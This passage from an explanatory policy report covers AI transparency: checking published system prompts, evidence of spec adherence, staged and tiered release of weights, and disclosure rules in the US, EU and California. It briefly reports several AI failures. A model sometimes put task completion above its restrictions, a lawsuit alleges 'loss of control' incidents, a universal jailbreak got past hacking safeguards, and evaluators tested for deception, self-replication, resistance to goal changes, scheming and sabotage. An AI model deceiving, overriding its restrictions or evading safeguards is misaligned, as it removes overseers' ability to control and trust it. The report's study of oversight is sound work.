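The Future of Life Institute found no published prompts for deployed models at the other seven companies it assessed: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. However, OpenAI and Mistral have published prompts for coding agents. OpenAI publishes the basic instructions for Codex, so Willison could quote the rule about goblins. In April 2026, Codex gained a feature that keeps it working until it reaches a goal, and anyone could read the two prompts that largely implement the feature. Mistral released its Vibe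 coding agent with the main prompts in separate text files.

Programmers can often find a coding agent's prompt in the program on their own computers, as they did with Claude Code's, so a company gives up little by publishing it. OpenAI still keeps ChatGPT's prompt private, while Anthropic publishes the prompt for its Claude chatbot. If a company will publish only its chat prompt or its coding prompt, the chat prompt is more valuable to the public, because many chatbot users would never notice that an instruction was steering them.

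Publishing weights does not fill this gap either. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute pointed out that anyone hosting an open-weight model can choose its system prompt, but that DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu (now Z.ai) did not disclose the prompts they used on their own services. People who use DeepSeek's website therefore cannot check what instructions the model was given, even though its weights are public.

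### Checking that the published prompt is the one in use

A company could publish one prompt and run another. The AI Futures Project thinks ordinary corporate law mostly solves this problem, as it does when a food company lies about calories, because regulators, investors and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. This deterrent only works if the company's claim is specific enough to be proven false. "This is the complete text that the Claude app sent to the model from 9 November" would be easier to disprove than "We share our prompts." Liability also deters lies more effectively than it prevents carelessness, which may have caused Grok's missing line in July 2025.

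Employees can expose a lie that outsiders would miss. The AI Futures Project wants laws that protect and reward people who report that their company is using a secret spec. Such laws would probably work better for specs than for prompts, since training a model involves a whole team, while the person who changes a prompt may be the only one who knows about it.

Protection also varies a great deal between companies. The Future of Life Institute scored how well company policies protect staff who report deception of evaluators, regulators or the public. Anthropic, Google and Meta got 10 out of 10, OpenAI got 2, and xAI and the other four companies got 0, though a 0 may just mean that the institute found no information. A good policy doesn't guarantee protection in practice, and the institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. California's law on frontier AI protects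 employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of that law, so someone who discovered a hidden instruction to favour an advertiser might not be protected.

Outsiders can also test whether the product uses the published prompt. Fable 5.1's published prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison made the same request, he got nearly the same reply, including the axolotl, which is strong evidence that the passage was in use. For a fuller test, outsiders could give the same model the published prompt through the API, ask it and the product the same set of questions, and look for consistent differences in the answers.

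Such tests can confirm that a passage is present, but they can miss an extra instruction if nobody asks about the subject that triggers it. They can miss a backdoor in weights for the same reason. Asking the model for its prompt is even less reliable. In July 2025 a user reported that xAI's Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its instructions. Willison first took this as a sign of secrecy, then learned that a display fault might have hidden the text. He added that the prompt other people had obtained from the model might have come from a web search.

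The most rigorous check would be a technical one, such as the hardware-signed attestation that Alan Chan suggests in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. In one possible design, a secure chip in the company's server holds a secret key that the company cannot copy. The chip computes a hash of the prompt the server has loaded and signs the hash with the key. An outsider then verifies the signature and checks that the signed hash matches the hash of the published prompt.

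Attestation would have to cover the template, the optional blocks and the rules for combining them, or the company could add text after the check. It would prove nothing about what training had put into the weights. Chan warns that attestation might slow the service, and that a company may accept the slowdown only if competitors do too. He presents it as a commitment a developer could make for the future. Until it exists, a precise public statement backed by an outside auditor with access to the live system is probably the best assurance a company can give.

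### Evidence that a model follows its spec

The public learns little from even a genuine spec if the model doesn't follow it. Chan notes that a company could respond to public criticism by rewriting the spec without changing the model. He therefore proposes that developers publish evidence of how closely their models follow their specs.

Before release, the developer would report a test for every behaviour in the spec or explain why there is none. Chan points to a gap in the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, which covers data destruction but does not clearly test whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should. After release, the developer would regularly publish results from real use, because tests can miss problems that appear only in very long conversations.

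The developer would also keep a public list of serious violations. Each entry would describe the violation and its severity, the company's investigation, the repairs, and the changes made to prevent a repeat. An entry on Grok could have settled what the May 2025 instruction said. The list would also help outsiders judge whether a new incident was isolated or part of a pattern.

Finally, Chan wants companies to describe how they make sure their models follow their specs, including who is responsible and how they prevent unauthorised changes to the prompt. He found that xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025, three months after the white genocide incident, described no such measures.

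Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published specs when Chan wrote. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta has since committed to publishing a spec, along with test results on how well its models follow it.

Chan acknowledges weaknesses in his proposal. Nobody knows whether 98% adherence is meaningfully better than 95%, two companies may test the same behaviour in different ways, and outsiders may be unable to verify the figures. A company under pressure to report high scores might also make its spec vaguer or leave out the difficult parts. A developer should therefore publish its scores next to a record of changes to the spec, so that readers can see whether the model improved or the spec became easier to follow. The list of violations has fewer of these problems, because users can compare it with what they saw. A company could also start one without waiting for better tests.

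Chan adds that businesses that build products on someone else's model could publish their own specs, which might tell users more than the model developer's spec does. OpenAI is unlikely to specify how a law firm's chatbot should handle a question about eviction, but the firm has the expertise to decide that and a strong reason to get it right.

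## How to release a model in stages or by risk tier

Developers cannot take back model weights once they publish them, so they have looked for options between keeping a model closed and letting anyone download it. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and checks the results before each one. In a tiered release, the developer sorts models into risk classes and sets release conditions for each class. A developer can combine the two by requiring a staged release for models in a particular tier.

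### GPT-2 and later staged releases

OpenAI made the best-known early staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to produce disinformation and spam. It published the model in four sizes, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November, with the two middle sizes in May and August. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), OpenAI spent those nine months on research, some of it with outside partners. At the end, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

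That outcome was reassuring, but staging by size has a flaw. At each step, OpenAI permanently released a stronger model based on how people had used a weaker one. Spammers might have found the largest GPT-2 useful even if they had no use for the smallest. In hindsight the stakes were low, since even the largest GPT-2 was almost eighty times smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Solaiman notes that the approach was controversial, though some researchers continued to recommend it.

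In 2022 Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages. It first let people use the model on a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch. A waiting period therefore works only if the developer can keep the weights secure, and a developer that can't should plan as if they could become public at any time.

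Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recounts two staged releases from 2026. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Anthropic first gave the model only to selected users, including defenders of critical software. OpenAI likewise gave selected users first access to the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra.

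In these releases, the developer gives the same model to a growing group of users. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so Anthropic or OpenAI can stop at any stage or go back to an earlier one. This is a large improvement on GPT-2's staged release, because OpenAI could not undo any of those stages.

When Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to selected users, it could learn from them how much a defender can repair with the model. It could learn much less about what criminals would do with it, because it had chosen users who were not criminals. A first stage without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the next stage will be safe. The developer needs hired attackers to test the model during the first stage, and close monitoring when it admits users it has not vetted.

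### How long a stage should last

Solaiman found no standard length for a stage, but writes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Thinking Machines Lab, a US company that publishes open-weight models, wants stages to move quickly enough that defenders can use what they learn while it is still relevant.

Both are right about their own problem. Research into whether a chatbot makes people lonelier takes longer than two weeks, while a flaw in a browser may need repair within days. For cyber abilities, the speed of other developers also matters. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. During a nine-month wait like GPT-2's, someone else would probably publish weights with the same ability, ending the advantage the wait gave defenders before it was over.

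A developer should base the length of a stage on the work that has to happen during it. Suppose a model finds 500 serious flaws in widely used software. The developer could give the software's maintainers access first and wait until they have released fixes for, say, 90% of the flaws before starting the next stage. It should write this condition down before the stage starts, along with the name of the person who can halt the release. Without a written condition, the developer will start to treat three months without incident as evidence that wider release is safe, even if many of the flaws haven't been fixed.

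### Solaiman's scale

In a paper written at Hugging Face, Solaiman placed generative AI systems released between 2018 and 2022 on a six-level scale. The placements reflect how each developer first released its system, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can now download it.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with samples the developer picked | DeepMind's Gopher |
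| Staged | Access that grows over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app where they can enter requests | Midjourney |
| API | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including training data and code | BigScience's BLOOM |

Staged release moves a model through the other levels over time, so it fits awkwardly on this scale. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, for example, moved from hosted access to an API after seven months. The scale is still useful for planning a staged release because it shows how many levels there are before the weights become public.

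At most levels, a developer must also decide whether to admit everyone or only approved users, which Solaiman calls gating. Gating works fairly well on a hosted service, where the developer can revoke access, but badly for downloads, because approved researchers may pass the weights to colleagues or share their login details. Solaiman still considers it a useful barrier, but a developer that sends weights to approved laboratories should assume that others may get them.

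API access can reveal information that a developer has not released, even when the weights stay private. Solaiman mentions that people used a testing tool from the research group EleutherAI to work out the undisclosed sizes of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its API. However, OpenAI could still track how people used the models and limit the number of requests, which it couldn't have done if people had downloaded the weights.

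The six levels describe access to the model. Solaiman sorts everything that a developer might release into three groups:

1. Access to the model itself, which ranges from sending it questions to holding its weights.
2. Components that help people analyse risks, such as information about the training data, evaluation results and records of how the developer made its decisions.
3. Components that help people replicate the model, such as training code, settings like batch size (how many examples the model processes before each adjustment of its weights) and measurements recorded during training.

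The groups overlap. For example, people can search training data for bias, but they also need it to reproduce the model exactly. Still, the groups make it easier to see that a company can publish its evaluation results while keeping its weights closed. A published system prompt would fit best in the second group, since people read it to understand how a product behaves. Solaiman regards the third group as high risk because people can adapt those components for harmful purposes, so a developer that withholds dangerous weights should also be cautious about publishing their full training recipe.

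### DeepSeek's three levels

A developer using a scale of access still has to decide where each model belongs on it. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published rules for that decision in a 12-page public summary of its internal policy on systemic risk, which Cheng (2026) describes in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes behaviour such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

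In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators first assess what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the safeguards available on the intended channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses deception to explain the second step, since a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so. The absence of such a tendency is less reassuring when the weights are published, because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model to change how it behaves.

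DeepSeek assigns the level by comparing the model with two reference groups. One consists of the strongest models that anyone can download, and the other of the world's leading models that people can reach only through a controlled interface. If $s$ is the candidate's ability in one risk area, $o$ that of the strongest open-weight model and $f$ that of the frontier group, the rule is:

$$\text{level} = \begin{cases} \text{L1} & \text{if } s < o \\ \text{L2} & \text{if } o \le s < f \\ \text{L3} & \text{if } s \ge f \end{cases}$$

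Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a set of hacking tests and the frontier is at 80. A candidate that scores 70 is L2 for cyberattacks. If the same candidate trails the best open-weight model in biology, it is L1 there. DeepSeek does not average the two levels, and a model's general ranking does not affect either. A model that is mediocre overall but excellent at breaking into networks would therefore still face restrictions.

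The level determines what DeepSeek has to do before it publishes the weights:

- At L1, it may offer the model as a service and publish the weights once the model has passed the applicable safety assessment.
- At L2, it must compare the model's risks with its red lines, meaning the limits beyond which it considers a risk unacceptable. It must also apply strict mitigations, with priority for those that still work after release, and consider a staged release.
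- At L3, it must carry out the same red-line analysis, and may publish the weights only if the analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line. It has to record that margin internally.

Weights at L2 or L3 also need approval from a new AI ethics committee, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The committee has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice chairpersons, all from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary.

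Prioritising lasting mitigations means favouring pre-training data filtering, which DeepSeek lists among its measures, over filters on DeepSeek's website, because the effects of data filtering stay with the weights. The licence and acceptable-use terms also come with the weights, but they are unlikely to deter somebody who is planning a biological attack.

Reports differ slightly on which DeepSeek models must be tested without service-level safeguards. Cheng lists these tests as a condition for open weights at L2, while TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that every open-weight candidate must take them. TechNode's version makes more sense, because DeepSeek has to test a model before it can assign a level.

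Even the wider rule falls short of a worst-case test, so a developer that copies DeepSeek's policy should add hostile fine-tuning to it.

### Separate approval for hosting and for download

DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and its published weights separately. Approval for the website or API does not authorise a download (Exame, 2026). A model could therefore be available on DeepSeek's servers for months, or permanently, without customers being able to install their own copies.

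The policy's best feature is its separate approval processes for hosting a model and releasing its weights. A developer with only one process has to choose a standard that is either too strict for hosting or too lax for weights. With two, it can host a model for the public and monitor its use while it continues to test what a modified copy could do.

For each harm, DeepSeek records the estimated severity and likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the marginal and cumulative contributions to risk. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it does not go ahead with that release. According to Inc. Russia, it can then delay the model, substitute another version or limit particular abilities. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, reports that two competitors, Alibaba and Tencent, have already released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities.

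DeepSeek has not yet said it will withhold any particular model. The policy is too new to show whether the committee will refuse a release the rest of the company wants.

### Thinking Machines' two tests

Thinking Machines Lab published its approach on 31 July 2026, shortly after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The lab asks whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem", meaning the people and systems that would have to cope with the model's misuse, is ready.

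The first test covers which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is and what happens when someone removes its safeguards. The second covers defences. Organisations need to be able to repair their systems early and catch attacks in progress, and researchers need time to build AI tools for defence. The company recognises that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that each expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. Its answer is to move through stages such as access for vetted defenders, a monitored API and hosted fine-tuning, choosing the most open option the evidence supports at each stage.

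Hosted fine-tuning lets a customer adapt the model to its own work, which is one of the main attractions of open weights. The developer keeps the weights, can inspect the training material, and sees how people try to change the model. But the customer's data still goes to an outside company, so a hospital that wanted weights for privacy would gain little. The developer can also still withdraw the service.

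Inkling shows how the first test works in practice. Thinking Machines ran three kinds of test:

- Its own evaluations covered dangerous dual-use fields, wider misuse, and harmful requests paired with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.
- Four outside organisations got early access. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users and Scale AI for general misuse.
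- A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the worst the models could do.

The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Besides test scores, it considered whether the models' ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising them, would make a harmful ability easier to use. This was sensible because two models with the same knowledge of chemistry may differ greatly in how much help they give a beginner.

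The second test, readiness, mattered less for Inkling, which was behind the frontier, so the decision was mainly about marginal risk. Readiness would matter much more for a model with the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, and it is harder to measure. A developer could track how long software companies take to fix reported flaws, or how many hospitals and water companies have installed the fixes. For biology, it might look at how quickly laboratories could produce a vaccine.

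### What triggers a restriction

DeepSeek and Thinking Machines can both later decide to release a model they have held back, but for different reasons. Thinking Machines might publish the weights once defenders have fixed the flaws that the model can exploit, which makes the model less dangerous. DeepSeek's conditions also become easier to meet when other companies publish stronger models, which doesn't reduce the danger but means that others have already spread it.

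OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss combined a fixed limit, "High" capability, with a comparison against other open models.

| | DeepSeek's policy | Thinking Machines' tests | OpenAI's test of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a restriction** | Matching the strongest open-weight models in one risk area, with stricter conditions at the frontier | Evidence that the model or society's defences are not ready for wider access | An altered model that reaches "High", or a significant advance in the biological abilities of open models |
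| **Who decides** | An internal committee for L2 and L3 weights | The company | The company, after review by its internal Safety Advisory Group |
| **What outsiders see** | A model card with a summary of results and the reasons for release | A public account of internal, external and fine-tuning tests | A research paper with scores and an outline of the methods |

DeepSeek's policy sorts models by ability, but it also needs some assumption about who will use that ability. Concordia AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would work well inside that policy because it distinguishes four kinds of attacker. DeepSeek has already commissioned Concordia AI to assess one of its models.

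All of these arrangements leave the decision with the company that built the model, but outsiders can predict that decision more easily under some than under others. Someone who knew a DeepSeek model's scores could work out its level, whereas two reasonable people might disagree about whether an ecosystem is ready. This predictability is an advantage of DeepSeek's rule, although the rule has the drawback of depending on rivals.

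### Levels that move when rivals do

DeepSeek's rule has the rising-baseline problem. The candidate in the earlier example scored 70 on hacking tests when the best open-weight model scored 60. If a rival releases an open-weight model that scores 75, the candidate drops from L2 to L1, and DeepSeek no longer has to analyse it against the red lines or ask the committee for approval, even though the candidate hasn't changed.

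A less obvious fault of the upper boundary is that one company's restricted release can loosen the conditions for another company's open release. Suppose DeepSeek's candidate scores 82 while the closed frontier is at 80, so it is L3. A closed laboratory then launches a model that scores 90 and gives it only to vetted users. DeepSeek's candidate falls to L2 and no longer needs a documented safety margin, although criminals have gained almost nothing from the new closed model.

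Defenders of the policy can fairly reply that the levels only determine how much scrutiny a model gets, and that the red lines, which don't have to change in response to competitors, set the actual limit. They can also point out that DeepSeek's risk estimates include each model's cumulative contribution.

The first reply works at L2 and L3 but fails at L1, where the listed duties don't include the red-line analysis. If the strongest open-weight model were past a red line, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one without comparing it with the red lines. The "applicable safety assessment" at L1 might catch the problem, but a company shouldn't have to rely on that. DeepSeek could fix the rule by comparing every open-weight candidate with the red lines and using the levels only to add duties.

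The red lines are also somewhat provisional. DeepSeek bases them mainly on the judgement of frontier-safety experts and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage. It updates them continually, according to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek обмежить доступ до своїх найпотужніших моделей ШІ через ризик кібератак*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The company calls the rules precautionary commitments that apply until settled regulation exists.

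Expert judgement is hard to avoid when setting red lines, since nobody has run an experiment to show how much help a novice needs to cause a disaster. But a company could loosen a red line the week before a launch. To guard against this, it should date each version, publish the reasons for any change and apply the version that was in force when it began testing the model. A tighter limit could take effect immediately.

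### Records that outsiders cannot check

DeepSeek may publish L3 weights if it has an internal record of a sufficient safety margin. Outsiders cannot read that record, so they cannot tell whether the margin is sufficient or the committee simply wanted to release the model. Most of the committee's members come from teams with an interest in shipping products, and they work for the company whose decision they review. Liu doubts more generally that AI companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

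Under the policy, DeepSeek undertakes to publish a model card with every release that confirms the assessment, names the risk areas, summarises the results, including those of outside evaluators, and gives the reasons for the decision. This would be a big change from common practice in China. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by SemiAnalysis, a research company, which found published safety-test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers.

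Another reply is to have outsiders assess the model. Concordia AI published its report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 on 25 November. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, assessed a later version, DeepSeek 4.1, and found that it was much safer than earlier DeepSeek models but sometimes prioritized finishing a task over the restrictions on how it was supposed to work. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, argues in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that outsiders can examine open-weight models more thoroughly than closed ones.

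Li is right, but outsiders' findings come too late for this decision, because outsiders get the weights at the same time as everyone else. The findings may still improve the next decision, and the prospect of an embarrassing report may make the committee more careful.

An outside reviewer therefore has to see the evidence before publication. The developer could show the full record to a few qualified people and publish a shorter version that leaves out details useful to an attacker but gives the reference models, the date of the comparison, the scores and the size of the margin. Other laboratories could then at least repeat the comparison, which they could not do if a model card said only that the margin was "sufficient".

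### Who gains from a restriction

Restricting weights can also suit a company's commercial interests. If DeepSeek withholds the weights of an L3 model but sells access through its API, customers who would have run the model themselves must pay DeepSeek or use another model. Inc. Russia expects this could make corporate customers more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud services, though those that need to keep their data in-house could still choose open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others.

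Solaiman raises a broader version of this concern. Even when a developer admits many outsiders, it still chooses them, which can concentrate power in a few large companies. For example, if only selected users can access a powerful hacking model, large software companies might benefit first while a volunteer who maintains important free software waits for an invitation.

A developer can reduce this problem by publishing its admission rules and letting rejected applicants appeal. It should also say what evidence would end the restriction, so that a temporary measure does not become permanent for commercial reasons. Users would still lack the independence that comes with having their own copy of the weights. That loss is worth accepting for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for one that is slightly better than its rivals at writing advertisements.

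### The last stage

A developer can reverse every stage of a release except the publication of weights. Six months without incident on a monitored API means either that the host's safeguards worked or that few people tested them. The people most likely to misuse the model may have been waiting for a copy without monitoring, so the API record doesn't show how people will use the model once those safeguards are gone.

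Supporters of staged release can answer that the earlier stages are still useful because defenders can repair systems, researchers can find faults, and the developer can retrain the model or abandon the release before anything becomes permanent. Thinking Machines Lab also treats staged release as iterative, with no obligation to take the next step until the evidence supports it. This defence is convincing as long as the developer is prepared to stop.

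A public timetable makes stopping harder. If a company promises to release a model's weights in March, customers will buy hardware and plan products around that date, and a delay will look like a broken promise. The company should announce the conditions for publication and leave the date open. It should also treat publication as a new decision, with its own worst-case tests and approval, as is necessary with separate channels like DeepSeek's. A model that has done well at every earlier stage may still need to stay on the developer's servers permanently.

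## How to decide who sees what

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers still has to decide what to tell people about the model. Those who need information include a person who asks a chatbot about a medicine, a company that builds an app on the model, an auditor who looks for dangerous abilities and a regulator who investigates an accident. A document that suits one of them may be useless to another.

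### What each recipient needs

The public needs to know how a product is supposed to behave and what risks its developer has found. Few people will read a 25,000-word system prompt, but a journalist or hobbyist may read it for them. Public disclosure also reaches people no company would have thought to ask for a review. For example, Willison compared xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts with the published prompts on his own initiative.

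A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a hosted model needs to know what the model does badly, which uses the developer forbids, what text the developer adds to the bank's requests and when the model will change. The prompt for the developer's own chatbot is less useful to the bank, because the bank writes its own prompt. If the bank runs an open-weight model instead, it also needs test results for the model without service-level safeguards, because it will have to supply those safeguards itself.

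Auditors check whether a developer's claims are true, so they need evidence that the developer would not publish. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received unredacted internal material and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

An auditor also has to test the product that customers will get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for the safeguards on GPT-5.5's hacking abilities in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Access to the weights would not have been enough for that test, because AISI also needed the filters as OpenAI would run them at launch.

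Regulators have to find out whether a company obeyed the law and kept its promises. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Logs and internal incident reports might prove or disprove that allegation, but a system prompt could not.

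| Recipient | Task | Artefacts that help most |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Judge whether to trust a product, and notice hidden influence | System prompts, the model spec, summaries of test results, a list of serious violations |
| Customers who build on the model | Choose a model and use it safely | Model card, acceptable use policy, technical documentation, notice of changes |
| Auditors | Test the developer's claims | Versions without refusals, filters and thresholds, full test results, training records, access to staff |
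| Regulators | Enforce the law and investigate incidents | Incident reports, records of decisions, unredacted copies of public documents |

For each artefact, the developer should ask who needs it to do their job and what would happen if they leaked it. By that test, there is seldom a good reason to show a system prompt only to auditors. A leak of the weights, however, has the same effect as publishing them.

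### The US federal purchasing rules

The US government drew this line between prompts and weights in its rules for buying AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), in July 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful about facts and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

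The order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, to write guidance for them. The guidance had to let vendors be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the model's "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". It also had to avoid making vendors disclose specific model weights or other sensitive technical data "where practicable", which leaves room for exceptions.

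It is sensible to let agencies see the system prompt but not the weights. A purchasing officer can check a prompt for an instruction to favour a party but could not find such a preference in the weights. Every agency that held a copy of the weights would also be another place from which someone could steal them.

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance as Memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets two levels of documentation. At the minimum level, agencies must request four things from a vendor:

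1. An acceptable use policy, which distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses.
2. Model, system or data cards. These often summarise the training process, the known risks and the measures against them, and scores on standard tests. Vendors rarely produce all three types.
3. Resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides.
4. A way for users to report answers that violate the two principles.

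System prompts are not on this list. They appear at the enhanced level, which an agency may use if it needs more information for its planned use of the model. Vought notes that agencies may decide this is necessary for models that serve the public. The enhanced level has four parts:

- **Training and instructions.** The agency can ask what the developer did to make answers more factual, and for the system prompts that guide those answers, especially where reliable information is missing or contradictory. It can also ask which types of output the filters restrict, how the developer tests for bias with hired attackers, what training or development took place outside the United States, and what the developer changed to comply with foreign rules.
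- **Evaluations.** These include the results and methods of the vendor's own tests for bias, and scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty and accuracy on both ambiguous and straightforward questions. Some cases call for comparisons across languages.
- **Controls for the agency.** Examples are instructions that the agency can add to the existing system prompt, tools for comparing models, and features that make a model cite its sources.
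- **Changes by a reseller.** A vendor that did not develop the model has to disclose any filters, classifiers, system prompts or fine-tuning it has added.

The last part matters because agencies often buy AI through other companies. A developer could publish its full prompt, and a reseller could then add a paragraph the developer has never seen. The request about filters is also sensible, because it covers the types of output they restrict but not the thresholds.

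Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They should also state in each contract which disclosures are a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns vendors that failures could also lead to liability under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to make sure the prompt they give an agency is the one they run.

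The rules do not apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there where practicable. Agencies also don't have to apply them to models they acquire under a free, open-source licence, such as gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. This second exception is understandable, since a free download may involve no vendor who could sign a contract. Vought says agencies should have their own procedures for checking these models against the two principles before using them.

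M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. A developer that sells to the government should plan for the possibility that the next version will have different requirements.

### What a prompt leaves out

The obvious objection to these rules is that a vendor can hand over a neutral prompt for a model whose slant comes from its training. The AI Futures Project concedes that prompts have this limit.

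Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy makes a related criticism in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026). She argues that training data directly affects a model's slant, yet the memo does not call for vendors to disclose where that data came from. It also sets no minimum level of detail for model cards, so vendors can answer in generalities. She points out that the updated card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Vendors test their own models under these rules, and user complaints usually go to the vendor, which decides what to do about them.

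The objection is correct about prompts, but the executive order also lets vendors use specifications and evaluations. An evaluation measures how a model answers, whatever the cause. For example, a tester can ask for a speech in favour of a tax cut and another against it, then compare their length, tone and quality. An agency can do this with ordinary access to a hosted model.

Hickok's complaint about self-evaluation is therefore the more serious one. A vendor that knows the test questions can train its model to do well on them, so an agency should write some questions of its own and keep them secret. Hickok notes that M-26-04 doesn't mention independent evaluation, which an earlier OMB memo, M-25-22, requires for AI purchases. Agencies that stop at the minimum level are even worse off, because they may see neither the prompt nor a bias test.

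The neutrality principle depends on what a model's user can readily see, but under the memo that implements it, the documents go to the agency. Someone who asks a government chatbot about a disability benefit is also a user, and may never learn that the agency has the prompt. The agency could solve this by publishing the prompt.

### Disclosure laws in the European Union and California

The EU's AI Act specifies more explicitly which information goes to which recipient. It covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. California's SB 53 applies only to developers of very large models and focuses on catastrophic risk. The table compares the Act as adopted in 2024 with SB 53 as signed in 2025. Developers should check both for later amendments.

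| Recipient | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, on request | Reports of critical safety incidents; from the largest developers, also summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Businesses that build on the model | Enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties | No separate documents, but they can read the public ones |
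| The public | A summary of the content used for training | A transparency report for each new frontier model; from the largest developers, also a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of risk assessments |

Neither law requires developers to publish weights or system prompts.

The EU Act exempts a developer from the duties to regulators and downstream businesses if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The developer still has to publish the training summary and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

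The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably falls below the threshold. Its training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can do roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training:

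$$2.1 \times 10^{6} \text{ hours} \times 3600 \text{ s/hour} \times 10^{15} \text{ operations/s} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Chips rarely run at full speed during training, so the real figure is probably lower. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test for that risk and reduce it, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

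The exemption spares small developers and volunteers a lot of paperwork, but published weights are a poor substitute for the documentation it waives. A hospital with a copy of the weights can test the model, but it can't work out what the developer trained the model on or which tests the model failed. The hospital may need this information more than a customer of a hosted service, because it takes over work that a hosting company would otherwise do. A responsible developer should supply the documentation even where the law doesn't require it.

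SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It has no exemption for open models. Letting someone use a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a developer can invite outside testers before publishing its transparency report.

The California law lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This resembles the AI Futures Project's proposal for redacted specs, except that no outside specialist has to confirm the description. The five-year rule partly makes up for that, because an investigator may later be able to compare the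 redacted and full versions.

### One report for several readers

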